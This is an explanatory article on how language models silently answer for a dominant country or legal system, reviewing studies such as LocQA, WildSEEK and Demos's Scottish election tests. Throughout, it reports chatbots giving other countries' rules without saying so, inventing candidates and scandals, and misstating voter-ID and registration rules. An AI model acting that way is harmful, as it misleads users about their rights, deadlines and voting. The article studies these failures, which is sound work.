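# When AI models silently answer for a dominant country, law, dialect or custom instead of the one the user meant

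## What is silent context substitution?

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many questions whose right answer depends on their country, the law or religious school they follow, or the form of a language they speak. Users often leave that detail out, and the model frequently answers for the largest or best-documented possibility. Silent context substitution occurs when the user meant a different one and the answer gives no sign that the model made a choice.

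For example, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with LocQA, a set of questions whose answers differ by country. One question asked in Spanish for the national emergency phone number, and one reply was just "911". That is correct in Mexico, and *EMERGENCIAS 911*, a leaflet from the Mexico City courts (Poder Judicial CDMX), lists nine other countries in the Americas that use the same number, including the United States. But in Spain the general number for every kind of emergency is 112, according to the government's site, administracion.gob.es. Someone in Seville who got the reply "911" would have the wrong number and no sign that it was for another country.

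### The four conditions

Call the country, legal system, religious school, language variety or community for which an answer is correct its *context*. The *intended context* is the one the user had in mind, stated or not. The *dominant context* is the one with the most people, text or prestige among those the question could refer to. An answer is a silent substitution if four things hold at once:

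1. The correct answer differs between the contexts the question could refer to.
2. The user meant one of the less represented contexts.
3. The model answered for a dominant one.
4. Nothing in the answer shows which context it applies to.

Whether a country is dominant depends on which countries it is compared with. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models over-represent Spain among Spanish-speaking countries, at the expense of countries like Honduras and Bolivia. In the emergency number example, however, another country's number replaced Spain's.

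Whether a reply is a substitution depends on what the user meant, which may not appear anywhere in the conversation. If a user asks for the emergency number, "911" is correct for someone in Guadalajara, Mexico, but a substitution for someone in Seville, and nobody can tell which it is from the text alone.

Two other pieces of research come close to this definition. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) describe "institutional-framework misselection risk", the risk that a fluent, confident answer rests on the rules of a country that isn't the user's. Their example is a prompt about unemployment insurance coverage. A careful model names several countries or asks which one the user means, rather than silently describing the American scheme to someone in Germany. Their term covers only laws and public services, and the wrong country need not be a dominant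 one.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of real questions that people put to chatbots, includes a scoring rubric for American bias. When a question gives no clue to the country, an answer fails if it presents American agencies, dollar figures or laws as if they applied everywhere, and passes if it prominently flags them as American. This is very nearly a test for silent context substitution, limited to one dominant country, except that the rubric provides no way to check what the user meant.

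### Cases that fall just outside

The case changes if any one condition is missing. Suppose someone in Costa Rica asks for the emergency number. The model answers "911" because it defaults to Mexico or the United States, but the answer is still right because Costa Rica uses the same number. Mor-Lan and colleagues call this a collision. In their example, a model asked in Indonesian about the legal drinking age answers 21, which is the legal age in both Indonesia and the United States. The answer is correct for a user in Jakarta in this case, but no one can tell from it which country's rule the model used.

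In another LocQA exchange, a question in French about the signing of the constitution got a reply about the United States Constitution, with the date 17 September 1787. The researchers call this replacement of local facts by American ones "erasure". The answer is useless to a reader in Lyon, but the substitution isn't silent, because the words "United States" are a *scope statement*, a phrase that shows which context an answer applies to. The reader sees the wrong country at once and can ask again.

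No substitution takes place when the user meant the dominant context. One of the questions that Ceron and colleagues print is whether government agencies hire appraisal trainees. The answer lists the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Agriculture and other American employers, and points to the federal jobs site. It fails their rubric because the question named no country. If the person asking lived in Ohio, though, it was a good answer and nothing was substituted. The rubric therefore covers more than silent substitution, because it fails every unflagged American default, including those that served an American well.

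### Ignorance and invention

A model can also give a wrong local answer because it lacks the local fact, rather than because it chose the wrong place. Naming the country in the question helps tell these causes apart. If a model gives "911" as the emergency number when no country is named but "112" when the user mentions Spain, it had the fact but answered for the wrong country. If it still gets Spain wrong, missing knowledge is at least part of the problem.

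Mor-Lan and colleagues make this distinction between what a model can answer and what it will answer unprompted. They complain that most earlier tests of cultural knowledge named the country and so measured only what a model can answer. A user in La Paz might be given Mexico's labour law because the model has learned little about Bolivia's, or because it has learned the Bolivian rule but doesn't use it, and the text would look the same. More Bolivian data would help with the first problem but would do much less for the second.

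Silent context substitution differs from invention, the more famous failure known as hallucination, because the substituted answer is true somewhere. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes hallucination as fluent, confident output that is factually incorrect, which, read loosely, would also include giving "911" as the emergency number for Spain. A search for an invented statute or court case should find nothing. A search for a substituted statute finds a government website with the same words the model used, so the user comes away reassured.

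### Why the error is hard to see

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Neither is likely to help much when a model answers for the wrong country. An answer that wrongly assumes the user means American unemployment insurance can be consistent and cite genuine American sources. Readers get a warning only if they check which government runs the cited website.

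The error in the answer is an omission, such as a missing "in Mexico." *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study in which people looked for planted errors in a model's written reasoning, reports that omissions were the hardest kind to detect.

Even people looking for this fault disagree about which answers have it. Two of the WildSEEK researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.28 on American bias, and 0.40 after discussing their disagreements, the lowest of the criteria they compared. The rubric may explain some of the disagreement, and the sample was small. Still, ordinary users read less suspiciously than researchers with a checklist, so they may miss the fault more often.

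The users who most need an answer are the least able to catch this error. Wang and Suresh cite a report in a Canadian business magazine about AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. Accountants were correcting the guidance, which they could do because they already knew Canadian tax law and didn't need to ask an AI about it.

Palod and colleagues measured a similar effect by showing high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Among participants who saw only the answer, with no explanation, 29% of the answers they accepted were wrong when they had said they knew the solution. When they had said they could not solve the problem, the figure was 54%, no better than chance. These figures come from only 25 people, and physics problems differ from questions about tenancy law. But a newcomer to a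 country would probably be no better at spotting a rule from the wrong country than these participants were at spotting a wrong answer.

Studies of real conversations provide similar evidence. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), by Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof, describes a "silent mismatch", in which the model addresses a different goal from the user's and the response is plausible enough that neither side flags it. The study rates this as extremely common. Silent context substitution would be one variety among many. In their follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), language models rated each user's skill with AI and marked the failures in the conversations. For the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well, compared with 22.1% for the most skilled. Part of that gap is built in, because the rating treated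 passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. The rating also measured skill with AI, which is different from knowledge of one's local law.

People may also be inclined to act on a model's answer. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports an experiment in which lay participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer.

### When the user names the context, hints at it, or leaves it out

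How much blame a model deserves depends on what the user gave it to work with.

Sometimes the user names the context, for example "in Canada", "under Hanafi law" or "in European Portuguese". A model that then answers for a different context, such as the United States, has made a clear mistake.

Sometimes the user only hints at the intended context through a *cue*, which is anything in the conversation that points to it. In the WildSEEK rubric, a mention of the NHS or Universal Credit is enough to establish Britain, and a mention of a W-2, the American wage statement, is enough to establish the United States. The language of the question is a much weaker cue, though it is often the only one. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that French is an official language in 29 countries, so a question in French rules out many places but could still be about Switzerland, Haiti or Mali. The language may even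 point to the wrong country. Wang and Suresh consider immigrants, international students and others who write in the language they find easiest, which may not be the language of the country whose rules they live under. A Chinese speaker in Berlin who asks about sick pay in Chinese probably wants to know about German law.

Sometimes a question is *underspecified*, meaning that its correct answer depends on context it does not state. People leave out more than their location. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. They used a language model to sort 3,580 questions from five research test sets, and about 18% lacked information essential to any proper answer.

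If a question gives no cue at all, a model can't give one definite answer without a *default*, which is the context it supplies when the question leaves it open. Emergency numbers differ between Spanish-speaking countries, and if the model must pick one country, Mexico is a reasonable guess because it has the most Spanish speakers. So the choice of Mexico was at most half of what went wrong in Seville. The rest was that the model didn't say it had assumed Mexico. "In Mexico, 911" rests on the same guess, but it would have let the reader see that the guess was wrong. Asking which country the user meant would also have worked, though few people want that delay in an emergency.

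### Some terms about models

Where a default comes from, and whether anyone detects it, depends partly on how developers build and test AI models. A *base model* comes from the first stage of training and continues whatever text it receives. *Instruction tuning* is further training that turns it into an assistant that follows requests. To compare base and instruction-tuned models fairly, Mor-Lan and colleagues put three solved examples, such as 2+2, before each question so that the base models would give a short answer in the expected form.

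A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that a chatbot's operator places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. It can affect whether a model silently assumes a country, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. When Wang and Suresh told models in a system prompt to give only a single best answer, the models committed to one country's rules far more often than without it.

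An *LLM judge* is a language model that researchers use to label or score other models' answers. Judges are cheap and fast, but they have their own defaults, and one that assumes an American context may well accept an American answer as universal. Wang and Suresh avoided this risk by having a person label all 2,520 answers in their study. Mor-Lan and colleagues used a judge, checked 80 of its verdicts by hand, and agreed with 92% of them.

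## How often do models assume one country when the question names none?

Published figures range from about 9% to about 75%. Researchers asked different models different questions, and they differed on whether to count answers that openly name the country they apply to. The large studies did not record which country the user meant, so their figures show how often models pick one country, which includes more than silent substitution.

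### An early test with English legal problems

In 2023 Ryan and Hardie, two lawyers at the Open University in Britain, put six everyday legal problems to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard, three in May and three in October. They based the problems on queries to the free advice clinic they supervise, and worded them as someone with no legal training would. In *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, they report that 21% of the 24 first answers relied on the wrong country's law, usually American. They judged another 42% too generic to be useful, 25% wrong in law and 13% correct.

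One question came from a woman who had lost her job because she was pregnant. In England she has three months to bring a claim and must first contact the conciliation service ACAS. ChatGPT 4 and Bard answered from American law, and Bing suggested an "attorney" and a lawsuit. When Ryan and Hardie then asked whether any English law covered the problem, ChatGPT 4 gave the three-month limit and the need to contact ACAS, and earned full marks for accuracy. So the model already had the English rule when it answered from American law, and a woman who stopped reading after that first answer could have missed her deadline.

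ChatGPT 4, the only paid chatbot of the four, gave the most accurate advice overall, but it started from American law in its answers to all three May questions. The free ChatGPT 3.5 tended to be vaguer, and five of its six answers mentioned that the law depends on where you live. A vague answer is less useful to someone who needs to know a deadline, but it's also less likely to send them to the wrong country's courts.

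*We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Ryan and Hardie's summary for general readers, adds that the American basis of an answer was "often not stated or obvious". They also noticed a smaller version of the same fault. ChatGPT 4 used the phrase "the law of the UK" in five of its six answers, including the one on divorce, although Scotland has its own divorce law. Someone in Glasgow who asked the follow-up question about the UK could still have been given the law of England and Wales.

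About half of the May answers defaulted to American law, and Ryan and Hardie found this less common in October. The drop may not mean the models improved, because the questions had also changed. One of the October questions mentioned maintenance of £500 a month, which strongly suggests that the user lives in Britain. Another was about a neighbour's loud party, where most of the useful advice is common sense and would be the same in the United States.

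The percentages are weak evidence about today's models because they come from only 24 answers, given by chatbots that are now long out of date. But the test has an advantage over the bigger studies that followed. Ryan and Hardie wrote their questions on behalf of people in England, so they could call an American answer wrong without guessing which country was meant.

### Public rules, in English and Chinese

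Wang and Suresh studied how models handle public rules and services. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Paid leave and family leave policies", and removed anything that pointed to a country, including the names of laws and agencies. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and in Chinese.

Seven models, four developed in the United States and three in China, each answered the 60 prompts in two languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 answers. In one condition there was no system prompt. In another, the system prompt told the model to be helpful and to answer directly and concisely. In the third, it required only the model's "single best response".

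A bilingual annotator then labelled each answer by the country whose rules it mainly used. The options were the United States, China, another single country or region, several countries, or none in particular. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them, which is good for this kind of judgement.

An answer got the American label if it relied on American rules, whether it opened with "In the United States" or referred to the IRS without naming the country. An answer that names its country therefore still counts as a single-country answer. Wang and Suresh's figures show how often models settle on one country, but not how often the reader could tell that they had.

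| Answers that used one country's rules | No system prompt | One answer forced |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts, US rules: US-developed models | 29.2% | 69.6% |
| English prompts, US rules: Chinese-developed models | 16.1% | 81.1% |
| English prompts, US rules: all seven models | 24% | 74.5% |
| Chinese prompts, China's rules: US-developed models | 42.9% | 58.8% |
| Chinese prompts, China's rules: Chinese-developed models | 61.7% | 46.1% |
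| Chinese prompts, China's rules: all seven models | 51% | 53.3% |

The left-hand column is the better guide to ordinary chats. With no system prompt, US-developed models based 29.2% of their English answers on American rules, compared with 16.1% for Chinese-developed models and 24% for all seven models together. Most of the other English answers compared several countries or stayed general. The instruction to be helpful and concise barely changed these results.

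Wang and Suresh say the right-hand column should be read as a commitment test, which shows the country a model picks when it is told not to compare countries or ask the user. The 74.5% figure is therefore not the rate at which chatbots assume an American user. It still matters for products whose operators demand short, definite answers, because their instructions may push a model in the same direction.

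In English, the demand for one answer tripled the share of American answers. In Chinese, it hardly changed the share of answers about China, which was already about half. Among the Chinese-developed models that share fell, because many of their answers became general instead. So models seem to treat a question in Chinese as a question about China from the start, while in English much of the preference for the United States appears only when they are forced to choose. Even then, the US-developed models picked some other single country or region, a category that includes Britain, India and the European Union, in 21.2% of their forced English answers.

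Individual models also differed. Averaged over the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43%, Llama 3.1 8B in 49% and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%. All seven models leaned towards China in Chinese and towards the United States in English.

The 24% figure may be too low for real questions. The prompts read like encyclopedia headings, which call for an overview. Someone who asks "How much paid leave do I get?" wants a number, and a model would probably be quicker to pick a country in order to give one. The Chinese prompts also hint at a country in a way the English prompts don't, because they use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but mostly not used in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of language from the effects of translation or of hidden instructions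 that companies add.

### Everyday facts in twelve languages

LocQA, the test behind the emergency number example, covers many more languages. It has 44 questions about facts that vary from place to place, such as when the fiscal year starts, what shape a stop sign is, and whether it is legal to turn right on a red light. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the correct answers for 49 locales. Spanish has 20 of these, English and French have seven each, German has three, and the other eight languages have one or two. Mor-Lan and colleagues then asked 32 models the questions, with no instructions and no clue to the country except the language.

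Since many countries share the American answer, the researchers subtract the overlap they would expect:

**US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers**

The observed share is the proportion of questions where the model's response includes the American answer, alone or alongside others. The expected share is the average, over all questions, of the fraction of the language's locales that have the same answer as the United States.

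Here is a small invented example. Suppose two countries speak a language, and a model answers four questions in it.

| Question | Fraction of the two countries that share the US answer | Does the response include the US answer? |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the working week | 1 | Yes |
| Legal drinking age | 0.5 | Yes |
| Emergency number | 0 | Yes, next to the local number |
| Currency | 0 | No |

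The expected share is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 37.5%. The observed share is three out of four, or 75%. The US bias is the difference, 37.5 percentage points. The working-week question adds nothing to the bias because the American answer is right in both countries. The emergency-number question adds the most, even though the model also gave the local number.

Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated this for the real data in each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results. The American answer appeared in 50% of responses, against an expected 26%, a bias of 24 points. Falcon 3's bias was about zero, and Grok 4's was the highest, at 42 points. The bias was larger in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

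The 50% includes several kinds of response, some of them much worse for the user than others:

- In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model said that it depends on location and listed Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.
- In 8.7%, the model chose an answer that is valid in some of the places that speak the language and also happens to be the American one, like the "911" given to a Spanish speaker.
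- In 6.5%, an American answer replaced the local one altogether.
- In 1.4%, the model explained the local answer by comparing it with the United States.

The remaining 16% or so are presumably coincidences, where the American answer was also correct locally.

The most common kind, the added American answer, is mostly harmless. A Korean reader who sees +82 next to the word "Korea" can use that code and ignore the American one. Any silent substitutions of an American answer are among the responses in which the model chose or substituted one, which together make up about 15% of the total. Some of these weren't silent, like the reply about the United States Constitution, and others were right for some users. But the 15% leaves out all cases in which another large country displaced a smaller one, such as when someone in Mali was given France's rule.

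For those cases the researchers use another measure to compare places that share a language. A place scores a match whenever a response contains its correct answer. The researchers divide each place's share of the matches by the share it would have if models favoured no place. In an invented example, if Bolivia's expected share of the Spanish matches were 5% and its actual share were 3%, it would score 0.6. A score above 1 means that models favour the place, and a score below 1 means that they neglect it.

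| Language | Over-represented | Under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali |

The United States appears in the Spanish row because LocQA counts it as one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales. More populous places tended to score higher. An answer shared by several places counts as a match for all of them, so a small country can look well represented just because its neighbours have the same rule.

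The American bias also varied by subject. It was 30 points for questions about the state and the country, which include the emergency number, the currency and parental leave, but only 5 points for questions filed under law. The lower figure doesn't show that legal questions are safe, because the law group contains just three questions, on jaywalking, pepper spray and paid holidays. Two of these take a yes or no, so the American answer was already correct in more than half of the cases. Several other legal questions, such as those on the drinking age and the length of parental leave, are in the state and country group.

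A model that seldom gives a concrete answer will score low on LocQA's measure of American bias without being any fairer. In 18.2% of responses, the judge found neither a correct local answer nor the American one, because the model had refused, hedged or said something else. This share ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave more concrete answers did tend to score higher for American bias, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same when the researchers excluded the responses with neither answer.

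LocQA's questions are also vaguer than real speech. The translators had to keep every question ambiguous, so the Hebrew version asks about the "parliament". An Israeli would very likely say "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, which identifies the country. Real questions probably contain more such hints, which would make models do better in practice, although they still gave some American answers even when the researchers named the country.

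### Questions from real users

WildSEEK uses questions that people really typed, which avoids artificial wording. Ceron and colleagues collected 3,077 of them, all in English, from four public collections of chatbot conversations and donated prompts. They kept only questions on sensitive subjects, such as health, money, law, politics, personal safety and religion. Three models answered the questions with and without web search, and an LLM judge scored the answers.

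Their rubric is the only one in the three large studies that accounts for whether the reader could tell the answer was American. It passes an American answer only if the answer is flagged as American or includes advice to check local rules.

On this test, 9.13% of answers failed without web search and 13.13% failed with it. These are averages, and the failure rates differed between models. "Factual" questions have an answer that someone could look up, and "analytical" ones call for advice or judgement.

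| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | not tested | 10.2% | not tested |

With search, Gemini's failures fell by about a third, but Claude's roughly doubled and GPT-5.4's on analytical questions more than tripled. Ceron and colleagues describe the effect on Claude and GPT-5.4 as not significant, but their statistical test could detect only a decrease in the failure rate. With about 3,000 questions, a doubling is hard to attribute to chance. One plausible explanation for the increases is that a search in English returns many American pages, and the model repeats what it finds.

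The paper's text gives failure rates of 10.52% to 32.14% for the four worst criteria, which include American bias, but its tables don't match. The 9.13% falls below that range, and 32.14% doesn't appear in the tables. The table's averages are more reliable because they follow from the rates for each model.

The 9% is also a share of all the questions, including many that don't depend on where the user lives, such as "Foods high in protein" and "How do I establish boundaries?" Answers to these are unlikely to assume a country. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions were about law. If, for illustration, three in ten questions depended on the country, 9% of all answers would be about 30% of the answers where the country mattered.

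Other features of the study push the figure up. Some of the people asking were surely Americans, for whom an American answer was fine. Some of the failures also matter little. One example the researchers list under American bias is a reply to "Tell me the easiest way to make the most money" that suggests Craigslist, DoorDash and TaskRabbit. A reader in Nairobi would find that unhelpful, but is unlikely to be misled about their rights.

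The scoring is the weakest part. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts on American bias against only 31 answers labelled by people. It agreed with 83% of the labels. A judge that errs on about one answer in six can give only a rough estimate of a bias that appears in about one in eleven, especially when the human labellers had trouble agreeing with each other. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the 9% figure itself, because the same judge scored them all.

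### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the spread comes from what each group of researchers decided to count. Suppose someone asks about parental leave in Spanish, or in English for WildSEEK, and names no country. The three studies would score the possible replies like this:

| Reply | Wang and Suresh | Mor-Lan and colleagues | Ceron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American rule, with no country named | American | Contains the US answer | Fail |
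| "In the United States," then the American rule | American | Contains the US answer | Pass |
| The American, Mexican and Spanish rules, each labelled | Several countries | Contains the US answer | Pass |
| General remarks that fit any country | General | No US answer | Pass |

Only the top row can be a silent substitution. LocQA's 50% covers the top three rows, Wang and Suresh's 24% covers the top two, and WildSEEK's 9% covers only the top row. However, WildSEEK's denominator includes thousands of questions for which only the last row would make sense. Counting only the LocQA responses in which an American answer was chosen or replaced the local one lowers its figure to about 15%, which makes the gap between the studies much smaller.

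The studies also differ in language, since LocQA's American figures exclude English and WildSEEK is entirely in English. Without a system prompt, Wang and Suresh's models relied on American rules in only about 1% of their Chinese answers, whereas Mor-Lan and colleagues found American answers across the languages they tested. Both results can be true, because LocQA's figure is an average over 11 languages, and its most common case is an American answer added to a local one, which Wang and Suresh would have classified under several countries. China is also by far the largest Chinese-speaking country, so models may be unlikely to default to another country when answering in Chinese.

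Together, the studies suggest that when the answer depends on the country and the question gives no clue to which one, models answer for one dominant country perhaps between a tenth and a third of the time in English. To find out how many of those answers left the assumption unstated, and how many went to someone who lived elsewhere, researchers would need to study users whose country they know.

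All three large studies also started each conversation with no chat history. Many chatbots can now draw on a user's earlier conversations, which might reveal where the user lives, but this may not help much yet. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gave retrieval systems a long history of past chats, in which one or a few revealed something that the right answer depended on. The right mobile phone company to recommend, for example, depends on the user's country. For questions that depended on age, location, or religion and culture, the best system had a revealing conversation among its top five results about 3% of the time. The researchers made the test hard on purpose by picking revealing conversations that had as little as possible in common with the question. The difficulty is still realistic, because someone's country is more likely to come up in a chat about train tickets than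 in one about phone contracts.

### The models behind the figures

The results come from models that companies have since replaced, and some were small or cheap even when new. Wang and Suresh tested GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models. LocQA's 32 models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and many open models. All of these models and the four in WildSEEK are older than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

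Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested whether 23 models, including Claude Fable 5, give the kind of personal legal advice that American law reserves for lawyers. They built 65 scenarios from American court cases and stated the user's location in half of the conversations. Overall, 58.4% of responses contained such advice. Nearly all of the models gave it more often when they knew the location, but the typical difference was only 4.4 percentage points, even though family law and foreclosure rules vary from state to state. Lawyers who read some of the transcripts complained that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts.

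Escher and colleagues didn't record which place the models assumed, so their study can't show whether newer ones are less likely to assume the United States, but one reply is suggestive. In July 2026 they told GPT-5.5 Pro about a worker who had shouted "I resign, effective immediately" at a manager and walked out, and asked whether that counted as a resignation. The answer began "Assuming you're in California". Wang and Suresh would have labelled this American, Ceron and colleagues would have passed it, and a reader in Leeds would have known to ask again. However, this is a single reply, obtained through a university's own web interface. Most of the researchers work at Berkeley, so something outside the question may have led the model to guess California.

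## Do models keep to a small legal system, or to a place the user has named?

Naming the place helps, but it does not make a model reliable. For example, ChatGPT 4 gave the right English deadline once Ryan and Hardie mentioned English law. But in larger tests that named the election, city or country, models still gave many wrong rules. Some of those errors look like rules from another place, though in the most detailed study the models mostly cited law from the right place and described it wrongly.

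### Voter identification in Scotland

Scotland holds its own parliamentary and council elections, and some of the rules differ from those for the UK Parliament. An election there is a good test of whether a model keeps to the law of a smaller unit inside a larger state. *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), by the London think tank Demos, tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026. According to Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, the tests all took place on 27 March, and each service got 75 questions about three real constituencies.

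Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that 34.1% of the responses contained factual errors. Robinson gives error rates of 56% for Replika, 46% for ChatGPT, 22% for Gemini and 9% for Grok. If all five services count equally, the rate for Google AI Overviews was about 37%. The errors included a wrong election date, an invented candidate and two made-up scandals. Some answers also said that voters needed identification at the polling station.

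They didn't. North Lanarkshire Council's *Voter ID at elections* tells residents that they need photo ID for general elections, but not for the Scottish Parliament election or for council elections. The Electoral Commission's *Voter ID* (2024), a booklet from the body that oversees British elections, and a briefing from the House of Commons Library set out the rules for the whole country:

| Where the voter lives | UK general election | Devolved parliament or assembly | Local council |
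|---|---|---|---|
| England | ID needed | None exists | ID needed |
| Scotland | ID needed | No ID | No ID |
| Wales | ID needed | No ID | No ID |
| Northern Ireland | ID needed | ID needed | ID needed |

A model has to account for the election as well as the place when it tells a voter in Scotland whether they need photo ID. The same person at the same polling station had to show it for the general election in July 2024 but not for the election in May 2026.

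The services probably took the rule from other UK elections, though a wrong answer doesn't show where a model got it. The rule does exist for general elections, and official pages apply it to Scots by name. In 2024 the Electoral Commission ran a campaign urging Scottish voters to check their ID before the UK general election. A model that found such a page and overlooked which election it was about would make this mistake. Out-of-date information is an unlikely explanation, because Scotland had no earlier ID rule for its own elections. A guess is harder to rule out, because "Do I need ID?" is a yes-or-no question that a model with no information about Scottish elections could easily get wrong.

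The 34.1% covers every kind of factual error, including the invented candidate, so it doesn't measure how often a service applied the wrong election's rules. But even an occasional mistake about ID could stop someone from voting. A Scottish minister had already warned, in a letter printed by The Edinburgh Reporter (2024), that people who wrongly thought they needed ID in May 2026 might not vote. Wrongly telling people that they don't need ID at a general election would usually do less harm because, as the House of Commons Library explains, a voter who turns up without ID can come back later the same day with an approved document.

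### State election rules in the United States and Germany

Chatbots have made similar mistakes about American states. Fortune (2024) reported that testers asked five chatbots about voting in Nevada in early 2024, and four wrongly said that registration closed weeks before Election Day. Nevada has allowed people to register on Election Day since 2019. The chatbots may have applied another state's rule, since many states close registration weeks ahead, or they may have relied on information about Nevada from before 2019.

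In October 2026, before the American midterm elections, researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Bot Mutiny also says that Claude gave too late a registration deadline for Michigan's 4th congressional district. That deadline could have come from another state or an earlier election, or Claude could have made it up.

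Researchers could partly separate these causes by checking each wrong answer against the rules of neighbouring places. The design of a 2024 project by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch would suit this check. The project tested four models with 817 prompts about elections in three German states, on topics that included voting dates. Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September and Brandenburg on 22 September, so if a model gave 22 September for Saxony, the date fairly clearly came from Brandenburg.

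### When the question names the country

LocQA includes a more general test of whether models keep to a stated place. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked their 32 models the questions again with the place stated first, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" A judge model checked whether each response gave the correct local answer or the American one. The researchers then compared each model's accuracy with the share of its errors that were the American answer.

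When models got a question wrong, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer more often. The correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those with more than 70% accuracy.

This doesn't mean that better models give more American answers, because they also make fewer errors. The two quantities combine like this:

**rate of wrong American answers = error rate × American share of errors**

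Here is an invented example with two models that each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that are the American answer | 60 | 40 |
| American share of errors | 20% | 40% |
| Rate of wrong American answers | 6% | 4% |

The American share of errors doubles in the stronger model, but its users get a third fewer wrong American answers. The stronger model would give as many wrong American answers as the weaker one only if 60% of its errors were American. The correlation therefore suggests that as models improve, their other errors fall faster than their American ones.

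Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the preference for the United States is more than a fallback for missing knowledge, because it persists in the models that know the most. That is plausible, but the type of question may explain some of the pattern. Some LocQA questions take a yes or no. If the local answer is no and the American answer is yes, every definite wrong answer is the American one. Strong models may make few mistakes on easy open questions, like the one about currency, but still answer wrongly when asked whether drivers may turn right on a red light. The American share of their errors would then rise even without any particular preference for the United States. Separate results for yes-or-no and open questions would help to settle this.

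These errors are harder for users to spot than those in the earlier LocQA test, because someone who has typed "Mexico" has less reason to wonder whether the answer gives another country's rule.

### Right city, wrong rule

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested how well models know the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 real questions from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems, and rewrote them as short scenarios. They removed anything that obviously pointed to one place, such as the name of a court. There were 25 scenarios each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic.

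The researchers then put every scenario to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each city. The prompt named the city and asked for an answer, an exact reference to a law that supported it, and a summary of that law. Because the models' replies often varied, they ran each prompt ten times and kept the most frequent response. This gave 900 responses to check.

Two lawyers looked up the references and compared the real text with the models' summaries. They called a summary a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects, and a major one if it was worse. On responses that both lawyers labelled, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66, much higher than the 0.28 that the WildSEEK researchers first reached on American bias.

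One of the minor errors was in an answer about a tenant in Los Angeles whose landlord had kept a deposit for 45 days. The model correctly said the limit in California is 21 days, but cited the wrong subsection. A major error was in an answer about a defendant in Sydney who was thinking of fleeing before trial. The model cited a section of a real New South Wales law and said it let the court issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about prisoners who want to challenge a parole decision.

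| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, leaving out "no law applies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The last column excludes replies that no written law applied, which the prompt allowed and which never counted as errors. Gemini gave this reply a quarter of the time, which lowered its measured error rate. Without these replies, the error rates rise for all three cities and the order stays the same.

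For users in Sydney, the models did much better on national law than on state law. They cited the Fair Work Act, which governs employment across Australia, 33 times and got it wrong 39% of the time. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, 32 times and got it wrong every time.

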